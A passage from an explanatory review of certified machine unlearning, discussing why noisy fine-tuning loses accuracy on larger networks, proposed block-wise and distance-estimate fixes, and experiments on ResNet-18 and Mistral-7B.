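Noise strong enough for a useful guarantee can severely reduce a larger network's accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further training steps.

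Larger models make this worse because noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d. If σ is 0.1, the length is about 14 for a network with 20,000 weights and about 330 for one with 11 million, while the length of a clipped gradient stays at C₁ or less. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes large models difficult. In their experiments with a fixed public network, they avoid the problem by keeping the part that needs noise small.

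Dolgova and Stich also argue that noisy fine-tuning cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The proof covers any two starting points after clipping, including random weights. If unlearning from the trained model misses a target accuracy 1% of the time, then with ε = 1 the same procedure must miss it at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. Starting from random weights and using only retained data is retraining, so retraining could be just as fast.

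In the run that Koloskova and colleagues illustrate, γλ is 0.5, so weight decay halves the old weights at every step and shrinks them to about a billionth of their original size after 30 steps. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the network recovered quickly because it still held useful information from the original training. The savings in their experiments may instead have come from a better starting point for training or from the choice of settings, which varied with the computing budget.

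Dolgova and Stich propose two changes. The first divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. This shortens the noise vector in each step, and the remaining blocks can help preserve accuracy. But the privacy losses from the blocks add up, so each block has to meet a stricter limit, which offsets at least part of the gain.

The second change is to replace the limit C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models when both are trained with matched random choices. If that distance is small, much less noise is enough, and the argument about random starting weights no longer applies. With these changes, noisy fine-tuning lost much less accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the certificate now depends on an estimate instead of a proven bound. Small changes early in training can send two networks to different regions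 of the loss surface even with the same seed, so the estimate may be large or unreliable.

The worst-case proofs may also require more noise than necessary. Dolgova and Stich prove a minimum noise level for noisy fine-tuning, but their result applies only to this style of proof, so a better analysis might allow less. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues cannot prove a guarantee, but it found very small lower bounds on ε for both noisy fine-tuning and Rewind-to-Delete, even though the auditor knew the initial weights and the order of the data.

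### The largest certified networks

The largest network with a stated size in these experiments is Mu and Klabjan's ResNet-18, which has 11,160,258 weights, but its certificate has little practical meaning because ε is so high. Koloskova and colleagues kept ε at 1 and added noise to only part of the network, about 20,000 weights.

Mu and Klabjan also tried rewinding on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning it with small adapters. They deleted the mathematical tasks from the fine-tuning data and scored how closely the model's answers to those tasks matched the reference answers. The score was 0.158 before unlearning, 0.094 after retraining and 0.101 after rewinding by one epoch of three. Continuing from the finished model for one epoch, which took the same computation, gave 0.104. The experiment measured only the model's answers and did not certify unlearning.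 The 2026 survey *SoK* still describes the difficulty of certifying unlearning for non-convex losses as a barrier to using it in large deep models.
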